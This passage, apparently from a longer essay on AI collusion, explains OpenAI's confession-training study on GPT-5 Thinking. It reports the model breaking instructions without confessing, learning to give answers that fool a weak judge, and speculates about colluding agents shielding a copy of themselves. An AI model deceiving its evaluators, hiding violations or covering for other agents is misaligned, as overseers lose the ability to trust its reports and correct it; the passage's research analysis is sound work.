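A developer can also reward admissions during training, which doesn't require the model to believe a promise. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial with a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model. After the model answers a request, a second message asks it to list the instructions it should have followed, state whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about.

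A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty and completeness. The score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model can earn full reward both for a deceptive answer and for admitting the deception. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences with those numbers but got the counts wrong, then admitted the failure in its confession.

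In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's measure counts these as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%. OpenAI attributes most missed confessions to confusion about the instructions or unnoticed mistakes, not to deliberate deceit.

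Another experiment used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, and their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account with evidence is easier to produce than an invented one that will convince a judge. This may not hold for more capable models or longer training, and OpenAI calls the results a small-scale proof of concept.

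Confession training resembles leniency in that an admission brings a reward and no penalty. But the model in these tests had no partner, so it could not expect retaliation or race another agent to report. It also kept the reward for its original answer, so it could not lose a future gain from collusion by confessing. This also means that confessions reveal misbehaviour without making it less profitable.

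The method could still help with colluding agents. In the joint-task game, a confession would have to list the rule about complete logs and state whether the agent had followed it. An agent that had come to see acceptance as the rule might still answer incorrectly. If the principal used one agent's confession to penalise its partner, α would matter again, and an agent that had learned to admit its own faults might still protect a copy of itself.
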